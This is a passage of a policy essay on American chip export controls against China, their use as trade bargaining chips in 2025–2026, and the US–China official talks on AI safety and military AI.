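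By this reasoning, chip denial could make peace more secure by testing China's intentions as well as by slowing it down. But a test has to give a friendly rival a way to act differently from a hostile one, and the October 2022 announcement named no such step. Containment also has to be limited, but Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead.

Containment may also change the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, by Kate Koren and three colleagues at CSIS, a Washington think tank, records that Beijing saw the 2022 controls as economic coercion, not as a response to an imminent military threat. The United States added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to its main trade blacklist, the Entity List, from 2014 to 2018. It added 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, many of them for helping Russia get round sanctions. The controls also united people in China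 who had not previously been committed to doing without American technology.

A friendly China and a hostile one would both have reason to respond this way. Either would build its own chip industry and might restrict rare earths to gain leverage. If containment makes the two behave alike, Washington learns less about China's intentions from watching what it does. Yoder's argument is therefore strongest for controls that are narrow and stable and leave a cooperative China room to prosper. The American controls have covered a narrow range of products but have been far from stable.

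This argument conflicts with the promise to ease controls if China complies, because rewarding cooperative gestures would encourage false ones. In the example, pretending to be friendly is worth 2 under containment. If Washington adds a reward of more than 1 for good behaviour, pretending becomes worthwhile again. It would be safer to reward steps that weaken a hostile state as much as a friendly one, such as a cap on compute that inspectors can check.

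### Trading the controls for concessions

Washington's reopening of chip sales in 2025 and 2026 offers some evidence of how believable American promises are. According to CSIS, American governments had never before used export controls as something to bargain with. In the spring of 2025, after China restricted rare earths in response to new tariffs, the Trump administration imposed controls on chip-design software and on ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear security importance. In June it lifted them, allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 and at least implicitly agreed to impose no new controls on China. In return, China issued licences for rare earths.

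The new restrictions on affiliates of listed companies came three months later. American officials could say they were closing a loophole in an old rule, but Chinese officials had reason to think the June understanding had not lasted the summer. After the truce that autumn, the United States largely held off on new controls affecting China. It then issued the remote-access rule days before President Trump travelled to Shenzhen to meet Xi Jinping in November 2026.

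CSIS thinks Washington has damaged its credibility by trading away security measures for economic concessions. If it calls a measure vital to national security and then gives it up in a trade deal, allies will doubt that security was ever the purpose and will hesitate to join the next one. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and points out that Congress was working to tighten chip controls while the president relaxed them. A president who promised China lasting access could not be sure of delivering it.

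Even permitted sales can be slow. In a CSIS survey of chip and information technology companies in March 2026, 56 per cent said the government took more than 180 days on average to review a licence.

China's reaction suggests that it has little trust in the reopening. When Washington cut off chip-design software, Beijing moved funding to Chinese suppliers, and it kept up the effort after the restriction ended a few weeks later. Asia Times reported that by the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "a paucity of orders". China might have held back anyway to protect its own chipmakers, though distrust of American supply would give it more reason to protect them.

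Some of the record is encouraging. The controls turned out to be removable, which a denied state needs to know before it makes concessions to have them lifted. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* says the two governments made gradual progress in reducing tensions over the six months before the May summit. The paired suspensions of the American affiliates rule and the Chinese controls on rare earths have also lasted more than a year. Neither government has to trust the other for this arrangement to work, because each can answer a breach by reinstating its own measure.

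Such an exchange suits measures that a government can reimpose in full, but Washington cannot take back chips once it has sold them. The threat of retaliation also protects a bargain less well when power is shifting, because the state that has grown stronger has less to fear from it. The suspensions are therefore weak evidence that the two governments could keep a bargain about AI.

The trades also did not test the promise that matters most for preventing a war. Washington exchanged chips for rare earths and calmer trade relations, and did not ask China to limit its military AI or its compute. China has therefore learned that pressure can loosen the controls, but not whether restraint would. On balance, the two years show that a determined Chinese government can get some controls lifted, but that neither government can count on the result lasting longer than the other's current leaders find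 it convenient.

CSIS proposes that the two governments negotiate rules for export controls, covering how they add items and companies to their lists, how companies get off them, how officials check who is using the goods, and how far the controls reach into other countries. Such rules would make sudden changes less likely, though China still would not know how many chips it could buy. Chatham House would rely less on chip controls, since better algorithms and smuggling have weakened them. It wants the United States and its partners to add compute thresholds and checks on who uses advanced models, which would restrict China further without its agreement.

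Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Washington should refuse to ease chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety, as it did in 2024. A commitment to safer AI would be hard to check, and chips already delivered would keep working if China broke it. This objection is weaker against a deal that released chips in small batches, each after an inspection.

### The official talks on AI

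The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden, but the meeting achieved little. According to Carnegie, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted.

The next attempt came out of the Beijing summit of May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and that China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue". The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Putting AI under the trade talks lets both sides bargain over it, as happened with rare earths.

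CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that when Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

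Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only major military operations. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, which is the hardest thing for a rival to check, and Bessent mentioned no inspections.

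According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the two leaders did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls. Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. A cap on compute would first have to overcome the American objection. Salib expects that China will not accept a permanent second place, which suggests that China would object too.

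An alert channel could still prevent a war that neither side wanted. If an AI system broke into a military network by accident, an early warning might keep the other side from treating it as an attack. That would ease the problem of bad information, but it would not make either government's promises about its future strength more believable. None of the agreements announced by early December limits compute, covers attacks on data centres or sets terms for lifting the chip controls. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
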